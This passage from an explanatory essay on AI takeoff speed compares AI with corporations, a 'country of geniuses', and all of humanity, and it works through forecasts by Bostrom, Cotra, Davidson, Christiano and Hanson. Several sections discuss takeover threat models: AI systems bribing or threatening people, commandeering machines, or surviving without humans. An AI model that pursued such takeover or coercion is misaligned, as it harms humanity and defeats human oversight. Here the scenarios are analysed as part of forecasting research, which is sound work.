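| Managers don't hear what junior staff know | May shrink, because AI copies can share complete records |
| Law | Remains, though courts and regulators may act too slowly |
| Capital | Remains, because the company still needs chips, buildings and money |
| Competition | Remains as long as rivals have similar AI |
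| Physical inputs | Remains, because energy, materials and transport are still scarce |

The forum post *The UFAI among us* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") describes corporations as AI built out of people. It argues that they are good at passing information down a hierarchy but poor at passing it up. If AI copies solved that problem, as Patel expects they would in his automated firm, the company would be more capable than any existing one, and perhaps harder to restrain.

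Stross's example of Uber shows how speed could weaken the law. Uber had already spread around the world when a European court ruled, about eight years after the company was founded, that it was a taxi service. If AI managers thought 50 times as fast as people, they could do 400 years of thinking in those eight years. But their drivers would travel no faster, and new customers would still take time to sign up, so the company could not expand 50 times as fast.

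Competition currently restrains even the largest companies. For every person who works at Walmart, there are nearly 4,000 who don't. Yudkowsky notes that a company faces rivals of its own size, alliances of larger ones, governments and the public, all of whom think as fast as its staff and are at least as clever. If only one company had AI staff, that balance would end. If every company had them, rivals could still check one another, though ordinary people might have less influence over the outcome.

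Yudkowsky adds that an AI could improve its own algorithms, enlarge a single mind instead of connecting many small ones, and run copies that cooperate perfectly. It might also invent tactics no human has imagined. He concludes that we can't infer from corporations that superintelligence would be safe. This is a good reply to the optimists, but it doesn't show that AI will have all these advantages. He compares corporations with a paperclip maximiser, which he assumes wants to kill everyone and may be far cleverer than we are. A company staffed by today's error-prone models would differ much less from an ordinary company.

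He also objects to people who say that corporations are the real danger. In his view, they are changing the subject unless they first show that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely. Stross did argue that it was unlikely, but mostly by comparing belief in it to a religion, which is weak evidence about whether anyone can build it. A badly behaved company could also own a dangerous AI, so there may be reason to worry about both.

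### Responsibility for companies and AI

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List uses the comparison more narrowly, to ask who is responsible when a company or an AI system causes harm. He counts something as an agent if it has goals and beliefs about the world, and can act on those beliefs to pursue its goals. People walking down the same street are not a group agent, but a company can be, because economists and others cannot explain its behaviour well without treating it as having goals. List even suggests that a company could count as an AI system that runs on people instead of electronics, though none of this requires the company to be superintelligent.

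He cites formal results showing that a group's decision may differ from what its members think. Suppose three directors agree that their company should launch a drug only if it is safe, legal and profitable.

| Director | Safe? | Legal? | Profitable? | Should we launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

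If company rules require the directors to vote on each condition separately, all three conditions pass and the company launches the drug, even though no director thinks it should. If the drug harms people, each director can truthfully say they thought the launch was a mistake.

List calls it a responsibility gap when the blame that falls on individuals seems too small for the harm. His real-life example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987 and killed almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppy practices throughout the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that the law should hold organised groups themselves liable in such cases, sometimes even for crimes.

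Similar gaps could arise with AI. A self-driving car might kill someone even though its designers, owner and regulator had all been careful. List would hold an AI system responsible only if it could make moral judgments and act on them, had the information it needed and had control over its choices. He proposes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if it meets these conditions or a person or company takes on full responsibility. Insurance could pay for compensation, and a recorder like an aircraft's black box could help investigators find out why the system acted as it did. For AI that is not a moral agent, he suggests making its owners or operators pay for any harm, whether or not they were at fault.

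*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding when there are other ways to check quality, and that transferring liability may not close the gap without a separate reason to hold the group responsible. Others question whether groups are agents. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List's view with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals coordinate their intentions. If a company is only a set of coordinated individuals, it is a weaker precedent for holding an AI system itself responsible.

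List acknowledges that a company cannot act unless some of its members do, whereas an AI system may run with little or no human input. After a ferry sinks, investigators can question the crew and a court can punish a negligent manager. Fining an AI that owns nothing and doesn't care about money would achieve nothing. The most useful parts of company law for AI are therefore probably those that give owners a reason to prevent harm, such as compulsory insurance and liability without fault. These can work even if the AI is not a moral agent, provided the owners can afford the damages and the harm does not kill everyone who could claim them.

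The history of companies is much less useful for estimating takeoff speed, because a developer can upgrade every copy of a model at once. Yudkowsky observes that attempts to improve how a whole company thinks often just add bureaucracy. Thousands of AI copies may be similarly hard to coordinate, but we can't infer from this how fast developers can improve the model itself.

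## Comparing AI with all of humanity

The largest group we can compare AI with is humanity. It includes every company, university and government, as well as the farmers, builders and parents they depend on. A company can buy what it doesn't make and hire people it didn't train, but humanity has to make all its own goods and train all its own workers.

### The human and civilisation baselines

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom uses two baselines to describe how an AI system's ability might grow. The human baseline is the intellectual ability of a typical adult with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. The civilisation baseline is the combined intellectual ability of all of humanity. Takeoff starts when a system reaches the human baseline and ends when it reaches what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence, a level far above the civilisation baseline.

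Bostrom fixes both baselines at one date, so neither rises when people later get better tools. He suggests 2014, which means the typical adult in the comparison has a smartphone and a search engine but no chatbot.

Comparing AI with humanity at a fixed date gives us a stable unit for measuring progress, but it can mislead us about whether AI can rival people today. Suppose the medical researchers of 2014 could have found 100 new drugs in ten years, and an AI system can now find 100 in ten years by itself. The system matches the researchers of 2014, but it falls well short of today's researchers if they can find 160 in the same time by using it.

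No AI can outperform humanity if people are free to use it and do so sensibly. People could leave the task to the AI, so at worst they would get the same result. The AI could outperform them if its owner kept it from everyone else, but then we would have to compare it with people using whatever weaker AI they had.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, points out that people could in principle pass any test for superintelligence by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the test. The paper therefore compares AI with groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. To count as superintelligent, an AI must reliably outperform such groups on virtually all tasks, and take perhaps a tenth of the time. The group can leave a task to its best member, so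 it never counts as worse than one person in it. Such a group is roughly the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, so this standard is much lower than Richard Ngo's 8 billion people working for a year.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a moving standard, under which a system would be superintelligent once it did as well alone as it did together with a large group of people. They call this "human obsolescence" and think it could be a much higher bar, because people might use AI to greatly extend their own abilities. They decide against it, partly because the name could mislead people. Even if people could add nothing to the AI's thinking, they would still be needed to get work out of it that they found worthwhile.

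The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses individuals as its standard. An AI matches top experts if it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It only has to be able to do 10% of these jobs at once, but this must hold for any 10%, using half the country's AI computing power. A superintelligence must be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. Both definitions treat the AI as arriving in the present day, so this baseline is fixed too.

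This definition of superintelligence measures the gap in standard deviations. If the best person at some task is one in about 30,000, or four standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence would have to be twelve above it. Fewer than one person in 10^32 would be that good, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived, so nobody could check this against real people. The definition also compares the system with individuals, not groups, so a system could meet it and still do less physics than all the world's physicists together.

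### Four meanings of "as capable as civilisation"

Someone who predicts that AI will be as capable as civilisation could mean that it will:

- solve any problem that humanity could solve in a year
- produce as much as the world economy
- hold as much knowledge and skill as everyone alive
- keep itself running without human help.

An AI system could surpass humanity at research without being able to sustain itself physically, and the reverse is also possible. A research system might produce better science than all universities combined but be unable to make a chip, so that it relies on rented data centres and chips that people made in Taiwan. A colony of robots could run its own mines, power stations and factories, and slowly build copies of itself, without ever discovering anything.

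| Meaning | Research system | Robot colony |
|---|---|---|
| Solves any problem humanity could solve in a year | Probably, if the problems only take thinking | No |
| Produces as much as the world economy | No | Only if it becomes enormous |
| Holds as much knowledge and skill | More written knowledge, but less practical skill | No |
| Keeps itself running without people | No | Yes, at least for a while |

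How the research system compares with humanity at problem-solving depends on which problems count. For example, humanity solves the problem of making millions of AI chips every year. Ngo's standard covers only cognitive tasks, so the system could meet it by designing a better chip factory without building one.

To match the world economy, the system would have to be worth as much as all the food, housing, transport and medical care that people buy. The AI Futures Project calculated that if the leading AI companies' revenue kept growing 4.1-fold a year from about $20 billion, it would reach $100 trillion a year by around the end of 2031, close to the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. The forecasters admit that this extrapolation is somewhat silly, because every earlier technology sector that grew so fast eventually levelled off. They still give it some weight,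 since AI could in principle do everything.

Knowledge is the hardest of the four to judge, because people have never written down much of what they know how to do. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Nobody has tested this guess, but if he is right, a system that had read every book on chipmaking would still lack a large part of what humanity knows about it.

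### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, chose a standard between the firm and humanity. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he summed up what he calls powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition has three main components:

- **Quality.** The AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and writing.
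- **Number of copies.** The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together.
- **Speed.** Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though it may have to wait for experiments or slow software.

The AI can also use everything a remote worker can use, and can work by itself for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

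These components resemble Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, but Amodei requires less quality. An AI slightly better than a Nobel Prize winner in each field would meet his standard but fall far short of a quality superintelligence.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei repeated this definition and then set a higher standard. He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. This country could take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries took. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the same passage's claim that AI can operate hundreds of times faster than people.

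It is also unclear whether the 50 million already includes the extra speed. If it does, 5 million copies running at ten times human speed would count as 50 million. If it doesn't, 50 million copies running at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as 500 million people, and at 100 times human speed they would do as much as 5 billion. The country could therefore do as much thinking as anything from 50 million to 5 billion people.

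In his 2024 essay, Amodei wrote mainly about what the country could do for medicine, science and prosperity. In his 2026 essay, he asked how a national security adviser should respond to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Amodei was urging American policymakers and companies to treat it as possibly the most serious security threat in a century.

A firm would have been a poor comparison for that purpose, because firms operate under laws they don't make and pursue aims set by their owners. A country can contain people with many different aims, and it can spy, make alliances and go to war. So Amodei asked what aims the country might have, who might control it, and whether it could dominate the world. He also worried that it could cause mass unemployment even if it traded peacefully.

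A country also differs from humanity in having neighbours. Japan imports nearly all its oil and is still one of the most capable countries in the world. Similarly, a country of geniuses could depend on Taiwanese chips and human laboratory staff and still meet Amodei's definition. There can also be several such countries. In a later interview, Patel and Amodei discussed why China and America couldn't both have one.

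One objection is that a datacentre has no farms, soldiers or territory. Amodei replies that the geniuses could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research, or pay people to act for them. He adds that people already do plenty of work for someone they have never met. This is a good answer to the claim that AI can't have power without a body, but at first the country, like a company, would depend on people who could refuse to cooperate.

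Amodei's three components also don't determine how much the country would achieve. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Similarly, adding researchers gains nothing when the existing ones are waiting for chips or experiments.

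### How efficiently humanity uses its brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that humanity wastes much of its brainpower, so a count of 8 billion human brains greatly overstates what an AI would have to match.

A rough calculation partly supports this view. If one person in 1,000 does research for 1,800 hours a year, people collectively spend about one in every 5,000 hours of their lives on research, split among thousands of fields. Researchers also have to compress what they know into speech and writing, which their colleagues must then interpret. Genewein and colleagues note that AI copies could avoid this by sharing their experiences directly.

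The economist Robin Hanson, who has debated Yudkowsky on AI, thinks that human power lies in accumulated culture, trade and specialised tools, which no single mind can replace. On this view, the hours people spend outside research also contribute to it. A biologist depends on the glassmaker who made her microscope, the farmer who grew her lunch and the electrician who keeps her freezer running. Alone on an island, she would make very few discoveries, however clever she was.

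The two sides can draw opposite conclusions from the same history. Human brains have changed little since people invented farming, but humanity has become vastly more powerful. Yudkowsky observes that people could never use the gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves larger or faster brains. An AI could use its gains this way, so he expects it to improve much faster than civilisation has. A supporter of Hanson could answer that civilisation came this far without better brains, so brains were probably not what held it back. Bostrom (2009) is closer to Yudkowsky. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, he calls human brainpower arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation has developed.

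Yudkowsky's side also has a good reply to the island example, which is that an AI would arrive in a world full of libraries, factories and suppliers. It could read in weeks what humanity took centuries to write, and it could order a microscope instead of reinventing one. Hanson's side can respond that the AI would then be using civilisation, not replacing it. Lee's chip factories illustrate this, because the machines would be there but the skill to run them might be missing.

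Yudkowsky's paper sketches the opposing view, which he attributes roughly to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. In this view, no single AI would matter much compared with an economy of more than 7 billion people, which would continue to produce most progress in AI. Hanson still expected enormous changes, and Yudkowsky cites his prediction that AI could make the world economy double in size every one to twelve months.

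If most problems take exponentially more thinking for each further step of progress, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy would. Humanity would then be inefficient, and so would any population of AI systems that tried to overtake it. Yudkowsky lists this as one position in the debate but does not hold it.

Yudkowsky seems more likely to be right about problems that people can solve by thinking, such as proving a theorem. Only a handful of people are working on any given theorem, so an AI can outdo humanity at proving it without matching 8 billion brains. His case is weaker for work like making chips, where the skill is spread across many companies and partly unwritten. If Hanson is right, AI might still match civilisation at such work, but it would probably need specialists, tools and some form of trade, and would have to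 build up practical skill of its own.

### AI that could survive without people

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a milestone that tests this directly. A self-sufficient AI population consists of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could make more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra prefers this milestone to "AGI", which she thinks is too easy to water down. Readers interpret phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" very differently, while most people can picture machines continuing to run the world after everyone has died.

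At first, the AI systems would only have to repair and replace what they already had. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over a longer period, they would run short of some materials and face dangers such as geomagnetic storms. They would need to make scientific discoveries to deal with these problems, so the robot colony that never discovers anything would eventually fail Cotra's test.

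Cotra's test depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose AI could run every power station but companies still employed people to do it. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots before the power failed. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls this dependence on deployment an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their work within a couple of years of it becoming possible, and thinks that anyone who disagrees has a real disagreement with her about the future. She also considers the milestone relevant to extinction risk, because AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would soon stop working themselves. They might still take control of the world while relying on people for physical work.

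Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

Much of this gap comes from their different views on robots. Lee recalls visiting a university six years earlier to see small delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown, but the robots are still uncommon. He doubts that today's humanoid robots have good enough hands, and thinks the robots are far less durable than a human body, which can work for decades. Cotra suspects the robots' main problem is poor control, which better AI could fix.

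They also disagree about how many robots it would take. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, while Lee talks of 100 million or a billion. If manufacturers made 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, which might be enough for Cotra, but they wouldn't reach 100 million until the fourteenth year. How long each robot lasts matters even more. If each lasted only a week, the 5 million made in the tenth year would keep only about 100,000 working at any one time.

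Cotra responds to Lee's point about unwritten knowledge by arguing that companies have a strong reason to train AI on the skills of chip workers, because chip factories can't keep up with demand. She adds that more generally capable systems might also learn those skills through trial and error, as people do. Lee agrees that companies will try, but he isn't sure that replacing workers would make a chip factory much more productive. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest. A mine in Chile, for example, would still need someone on site even if only 1% of the work required a person.

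Robots might not be the only route. Cotra thinks that AI much cleverer than people could design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves without today's factories. Lee accepts that sufficiently clever AI would probably find some way, though he thinks it could take decades. Slow progress in robotics would therefore be good evidence against the robot route but weak evidence against the one Cotra describes.

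One weaker milestone that Cotra and Lee also discuss is an AI population that makes all the decisions and directs people through cameras and earpieces, so that its human workers need no special skills. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people would refuse to take part. He estimates the AIs would need tens of millions of human workers, while Cotra thinks thousands might be enough if robots did most of the physical work.

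Cotra would like researchers to estimate how many people AI depends on now and track how that number falls. She guesses it is tens of millions. At that level, AI systems that turned against humanity would need as many people to cooperate as there are in a country's workforce. If the number fell to a few thousand, the systems might be able to bribe or threaten enough people.

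## Estimating takeoff speed from these comparisons

Forecasters can use human groups in two ways to estimate how long takeoff will last. They can choose two groups of different sizes and calculate how long AI would take to go from matching the smaller to matching the larger. Or they can look for past cases of rapid growth and assume that AI will follow a similar course.

### Counting doublings

The world's largest employer has about 2.1 million staff, and the whole world has about 3.5 billion workers. Suppose AI now does as much work as that employer's staff. To match the world's workforce it has to grow about 1,700-fold. The number of doublings is

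n = log₂(3,500,000,000 / 2,100,000) ≈ 10.7

and takeoff lasts n times as long as one doubling.

| Time per doubling | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| 10 months | 8.9 years |
| 7 months | 6.2 years |
| 4 months | 3.6 years |
| 1 month | 11 months |

The world's AI computing power has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, takeoff would last 6.2 years if the computing power needed per worker-equivalent stayed the same. It would be shorter if models became more efficient, and longer if chips sat idle.

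The starting size is also a large source of error. Epoch's interval for OpenAI's AI workforce in 2025 runs from 400,000 to 300 million, which leaves 13.1 doublings to go at the low end and 3.5 at the high end. At seven months per doubling, takeoff would last 7.6 years or 2.1 years, respectively.

The calculation also includes the number of workers but not what they can do. Copies of an AI that is only good at translation could match the world's workforce in hours worked and still leave nearly all of its work undone. If the same AI learned to plan buildings or treat patients, that would matter far more than doubling the number of copies again, but the count would stay the same.

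The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the "workforces" of the leading American AI companies, counting AI systems as staff, will grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands. A company that went from 5,000 to 500,000 in two years would double its workforce every 3.6 months. *On Recursive Self-Improvement* also predicts that the AI staff will get smarter each month, which headcount doesn't measure.

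Finally, the doubling time may change. If every doubling takes 10 months, takeoff lasts 8.9 years. If the first takes 10 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, takeoff lasts 5.6 years. If each takes 10% longer, it lasts 14.8 years. A small trend in the doubling time therefore matters as much as the doubling time itself, and extending the current rate assumes there is no such trend.

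### Bostrom's equation and crossover

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom uses an equation that allows the rate to change:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort devoted to improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If 100 researchers raise a system's score by ten points in a year, and the next ten points take twice as much work, recalcitrance has doubled. The same researchers will then add only five points a year.

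Effort increases when the system starts to help with its own design. Suppose that the system eventually does nearly all the work, and that the amount it does is proportional to its intelligence. How fast its intelligence then grows depends on recalcitrance.

| As intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Growth in intelligence |
|---|---|
| Doubles | The same amount each year |
| Stays the same | Exponential, so each doubling takes equally long |
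| Halves | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |

In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time. No real system could do this, but growth might follow the pattern for a while before reaching a limit.

The equation is hard to use for forecasting because intelligence has no agreed unit. A system that can forecast the weather four days ahead may need far more than twice the computing power of one that can forecast it two days ahead, and nobody can say whether it is twice as intelligent. The choice of scale also affects whether growth looks exponential. Recent progress is a series of doublings on METR's time horizon, but it looks much more like a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by roughly the same number of points for each tenfold increase in computing power.

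Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. Suppose a project has 100 human researchers, and its AI does the work of another ten. If the AI's contribution doubles every year, it rises to 20, 40, 80 and then 160, so crossover comes during the fourth year. The total effort grows by 9% in the first year and 44% in the fourth, even though the AI's contribution grows at a constant rate throughout. An observer who watched only the total might think something had suddenly changed.

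In this example, the AI only has to do more work than the rest of its project, but AI projects also depend on chips, software and ideas from outside. The researcher Katja Grace, who ran the reading group on Bostrom's book, objected that a project would have to rival the whole world in producing useful inputs before it drove most of its own improvement. She accepted that people would put more effort into a promising project, but said that effort on particular projects increases all the time without any of them coming to rival the world. She therefore wanted numerical estimates of how fast the effort would grow and where crossover would be.

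The difference between the two standards can be large. Suppose the project has 1,000 researchers and the rest of the world contributes as much as 100,000 such researchers would. An AI whose contribution doubles every four months would take more than two years to go from matching the project to matching the rest of the world. During that time, other projects could improve their own AI, which would raise the level it has to match.

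Members of the reading group also questioned Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. One reason was that a human-level AI could read very quickly, so it would learn a great deal as soon as it had access to the internet. Members replied that developers would probably need to have it read most of the internet just to reach human level. Developers have since trained language models in roughly this way, so they have already used up most of this supposed source of sudden growth.

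### Davidson's and Christiano's measures

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, notes that the criteria for when takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. Tom Davidson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano each proposed more definite criteria.

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could easily take over 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could take over the rest as well. He contrasts this with Bostrom's takeoff, which begins only when AI reaches human level. Davidson thinks people disagree mainly about the earlier period, when AI is still below human level but already has huge effects.

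His best guess was that training AI for 100% of tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it for 20%. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. He expected the effective compute in the largest training runs to grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and perhaps 100-fold. At fivefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years. At 100-fold, it takes two. If AGI arrives by 2100, he gave these rough probabilities for the length of takeoff:

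| Length of takeoff | Counting tasks in the whole economy | Counting tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 10% | |
| Less than 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Less than 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Less than 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The columns differ because he expected AI to learn to do AI research before it could do most other work. By the time it could do 20% of tasks in the economy, it would already be speeding up its own development. He thought automating 20% of AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% would make it 1.8 times as fast.

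Davidson's 10,000-fold gap is a guess, and he gives arguments that it could be smaller or larger. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, and making an AI model three times larger takes roughly ten times as much training compute. If chimpanzees could not do even 20% of human tasks, the gap might therefore be very small. On the other hand, machines may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to automating the rest. AI might similarly reach 20% by methods that do not work for the other 80%.

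Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it starts its first one-year doubling. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, compared with around 3% today, so even a slow takeoff would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

Suppose output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 35% in four successive years, and doubles in a single year soon afterwards. Output more than doubles over the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If output instead grows by 3%, 3%, 5% and 10% and then doubles in the fifth year, the takeoff is fast.

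*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that steady progress in AI can fail this test. AI might improve gradually for many years while making up a tiny part of the economy, and affect total output only when it was about to overtake everything else. A reply in the paper's discussion includes a calculation of when this would happen, for AI that can fully substitute for people. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and AI output triples every year. When AI reaches 100 units, total output is 200, about twice the total four years earlier. A year later AI produces 300 units and the total doubles to 400, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

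If AI output quadruples every year instead, the total first doubles in a single year when AI output rises from 50 units to 200. Over the four years before that, the total rose only from about 100 to 150, so the takeoff is fast. Tripling is therefore roughly the dividing line. The fivefold annual growth in Li and Bye's projection of AI developers' revenue would be well above that line if it continued until AI was a large part of the economy. Few industries have grown that fast, even while small.

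### The case against using GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that economic growth is overrated as a measure of AI timelines and takeoff speed. He cares about the point of no return, after which people can do little to change how AI turns out. He thinks this could come well before or well after growth speeds up, and will probably come before. For example, AI systems might take control while the economy was still growing at its usual rate.

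A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* picks 1700 as the earliest time an observer of world output could have noticed that growth was taking off, and argues that the point of no return had already passed. This is a useful example of how late the evidence can arrive, though historians can only guess at world output in 1700, and an observer at the time had no such figures.

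Yudkowsky expects an even more abrupt change. In a 2021 discussion of Christiano's views, he said his main scenario was growth of 5% a year until everybody suddenly died. Christiano's test would classify this as a fast takeoff only if the AI's activity after that point counted as output.

GDP is also a poor measure of very large improvements in only part of the economy. Suppose a household spends half its income on goods that AI can make and half on goods that it cannot. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the household can buy 1.8 times as much of everything. If it becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the household can buy twice as much. Between the two cases, AI becomes a thousand times better at its half of the work, but measured output rises by only about 10%.

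Christiano argues that economic output is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantage. He expects AI that can double the economy in a year to arrive years after AI that is merely very powerful. This view seems reasonable if developers sell their systems as the technology improves, but much weaker if they hold them back.

In 2023 Christiano suggested a way to test the two views early. If takeoff is slow, AI revenue should grow to tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. If it is fast, revenue could have reached almost any level before takeoff, say between $10 million and $10 trillion. Suppose that level is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold steps in that range. Once revenue passes $1 billion, two of the six steps are ruled out, so the odds should shift towards slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At $200 billion, roughly what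 Li and Bye's projection implies for the end of 2026, the factor is 3.5.

Steven Byrnes replied that his belief in fast takeoff implies nothing about how much money today's AI will make, just as conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. He expects takeoff to come from a different kind of AI. He also pointed out that the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, so it had always been obvious that AI could earn $1 billion without any takeoff. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must still expect AI's earlier impact to stop somewhere, and asked where and why.

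Byrnes is right that passing $1 billion was weak evidence. But with each further tenfold rise, it gets harder to say that everybody expected it, and $200 billion is more than three times the size of the translation industry. A forecaster who believes in fast takeoff should be able to name a level of revenue that would change their mind.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. They agreed that machine intelligence would have an enormous impact and would probably arrive within a century. They mainly disagreed about whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake everyone else, and they argued from different precedents.

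Hanson treated economic history as a series of periods with different growth rates. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years after the rise of industry. Growth became nearly 300 times faster at the first change and 60 times faster at the second. If AI brings a third change of similar size, the economy will double every three weeks to three months.

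Hanson thought this growth would involve the whole economy. Useful innovations are mostly small and come from many places. They spread between firms over years, as rivals copy them, buy them or hire the people who understand them, so firms that get ahead rarely stay far ahead. Slow copying could help a leader for a time, so his argument depends more on innovations being small and scattered than on copying.

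He illustrated this with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools until it is large enough to take over the world. He then said that Douglas Engelbart's laboratory had fitted much of this description in the 1960s, when it developed the computer mouse and other tools meant to help people think and design better tools. The laboratory's ideas changed computing, but it did not gain the power that UberTool does in the example.

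Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough, because a mouse helps a researcher edit text faster but does not improve the brain that comes up with the ideas.

His own precedent was human evolution. Human brains are three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and have a broadly similar design. That difference was enough to take humans from using sticks and stones to walking on the moon, while other apes made no comparable progress. He argued that the last stages of this change took no great increase in evolutionary effort, so a modest improvement in an AI's design might produce an equally large jump in ability.

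The two therefore made very different predictions about a small team. Yudkowsky thought AI capability would probably increase quickly, over weeks or hours instead of years or decades, and locally, leaving one project's AI far ahead of everything else. He expected this AI to quickly develop technologies that would have taken people decades. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-built AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

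Neither of them predicted a transition that would be gradual by ordinary standards. Hanson expected that if his pattern held, the economy would double every three months, growing 16-fold in a year. It is therefore a mistake to cite him in support of decades of slow growth.

Hanson's precedents are better documented than Yudkowsky's, but there are only two, and the older estimates are very rough. Yudkowsky's precedent is a single case, and Christiano later gave a good reason to doubt that it applies to AI. Evolution did not select the ancestors of chimpanzees for building a civilisation, so that ability could be almost absent and then grow quickly once it started to matter. AI developers select for useful abilities from the beginning and sell systems that are only slightly useful, so a similarly sudden change is less likely.

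### Precedents for sudden change

AI Impacts looked for historical precedents for a fast takeoff as Christiano defines it, but over any timescale. It checked whether the economy had ever doubled without first completing a doubling over a period four times as long. The only clear case it found was between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, around the time that farming spread. The Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by this standard. The two great changes in Hanson's history therefore support different views, but the data are much better for the Industrial Revolution, which supports Christiano's.

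In a separate investigation of sudden jumps in technology, the same group had studied 37 trends by 2020 and found ten events that clearly advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at its previous rate. They included the first atomic bombs, which released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, and the steamship *Great Eastern*, which was much larger than any earlier ship. Four of the ten were faster ways to get a message, passengers or a weapon across the Atlantic.

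The chance that an ordinary technology jumps is lower than 10 in 37, because some trends had more than one of the ten events and the researchers had looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. The study does show that technology does not always advance smoothly. But a jump in one measure often has modest effects. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was a commercial failure, and shipbuilders did not build anything larger for about 40 years.

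The atomic bomb is a closer parallel for people who fear a sudden takeoff, because it affected the balance of power almost at once. Nuclear weapons are far more powerful than chemical explosives because they use the forces inside the nucleus, which are much stronger than the bonds between atoms. Nobody has identified a similar physical cause for a jump in AI, though Yudkowsky would say that an AI's ability to improve itself is a comparable change. Whether he is right depends on how well AI can do AI research, which we can now begin to measure.

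### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Economists often model research with two opposing effects. More research effort brings faster progress, but progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. One version of the model is

growth in A per year = L^λ A^(1−β)

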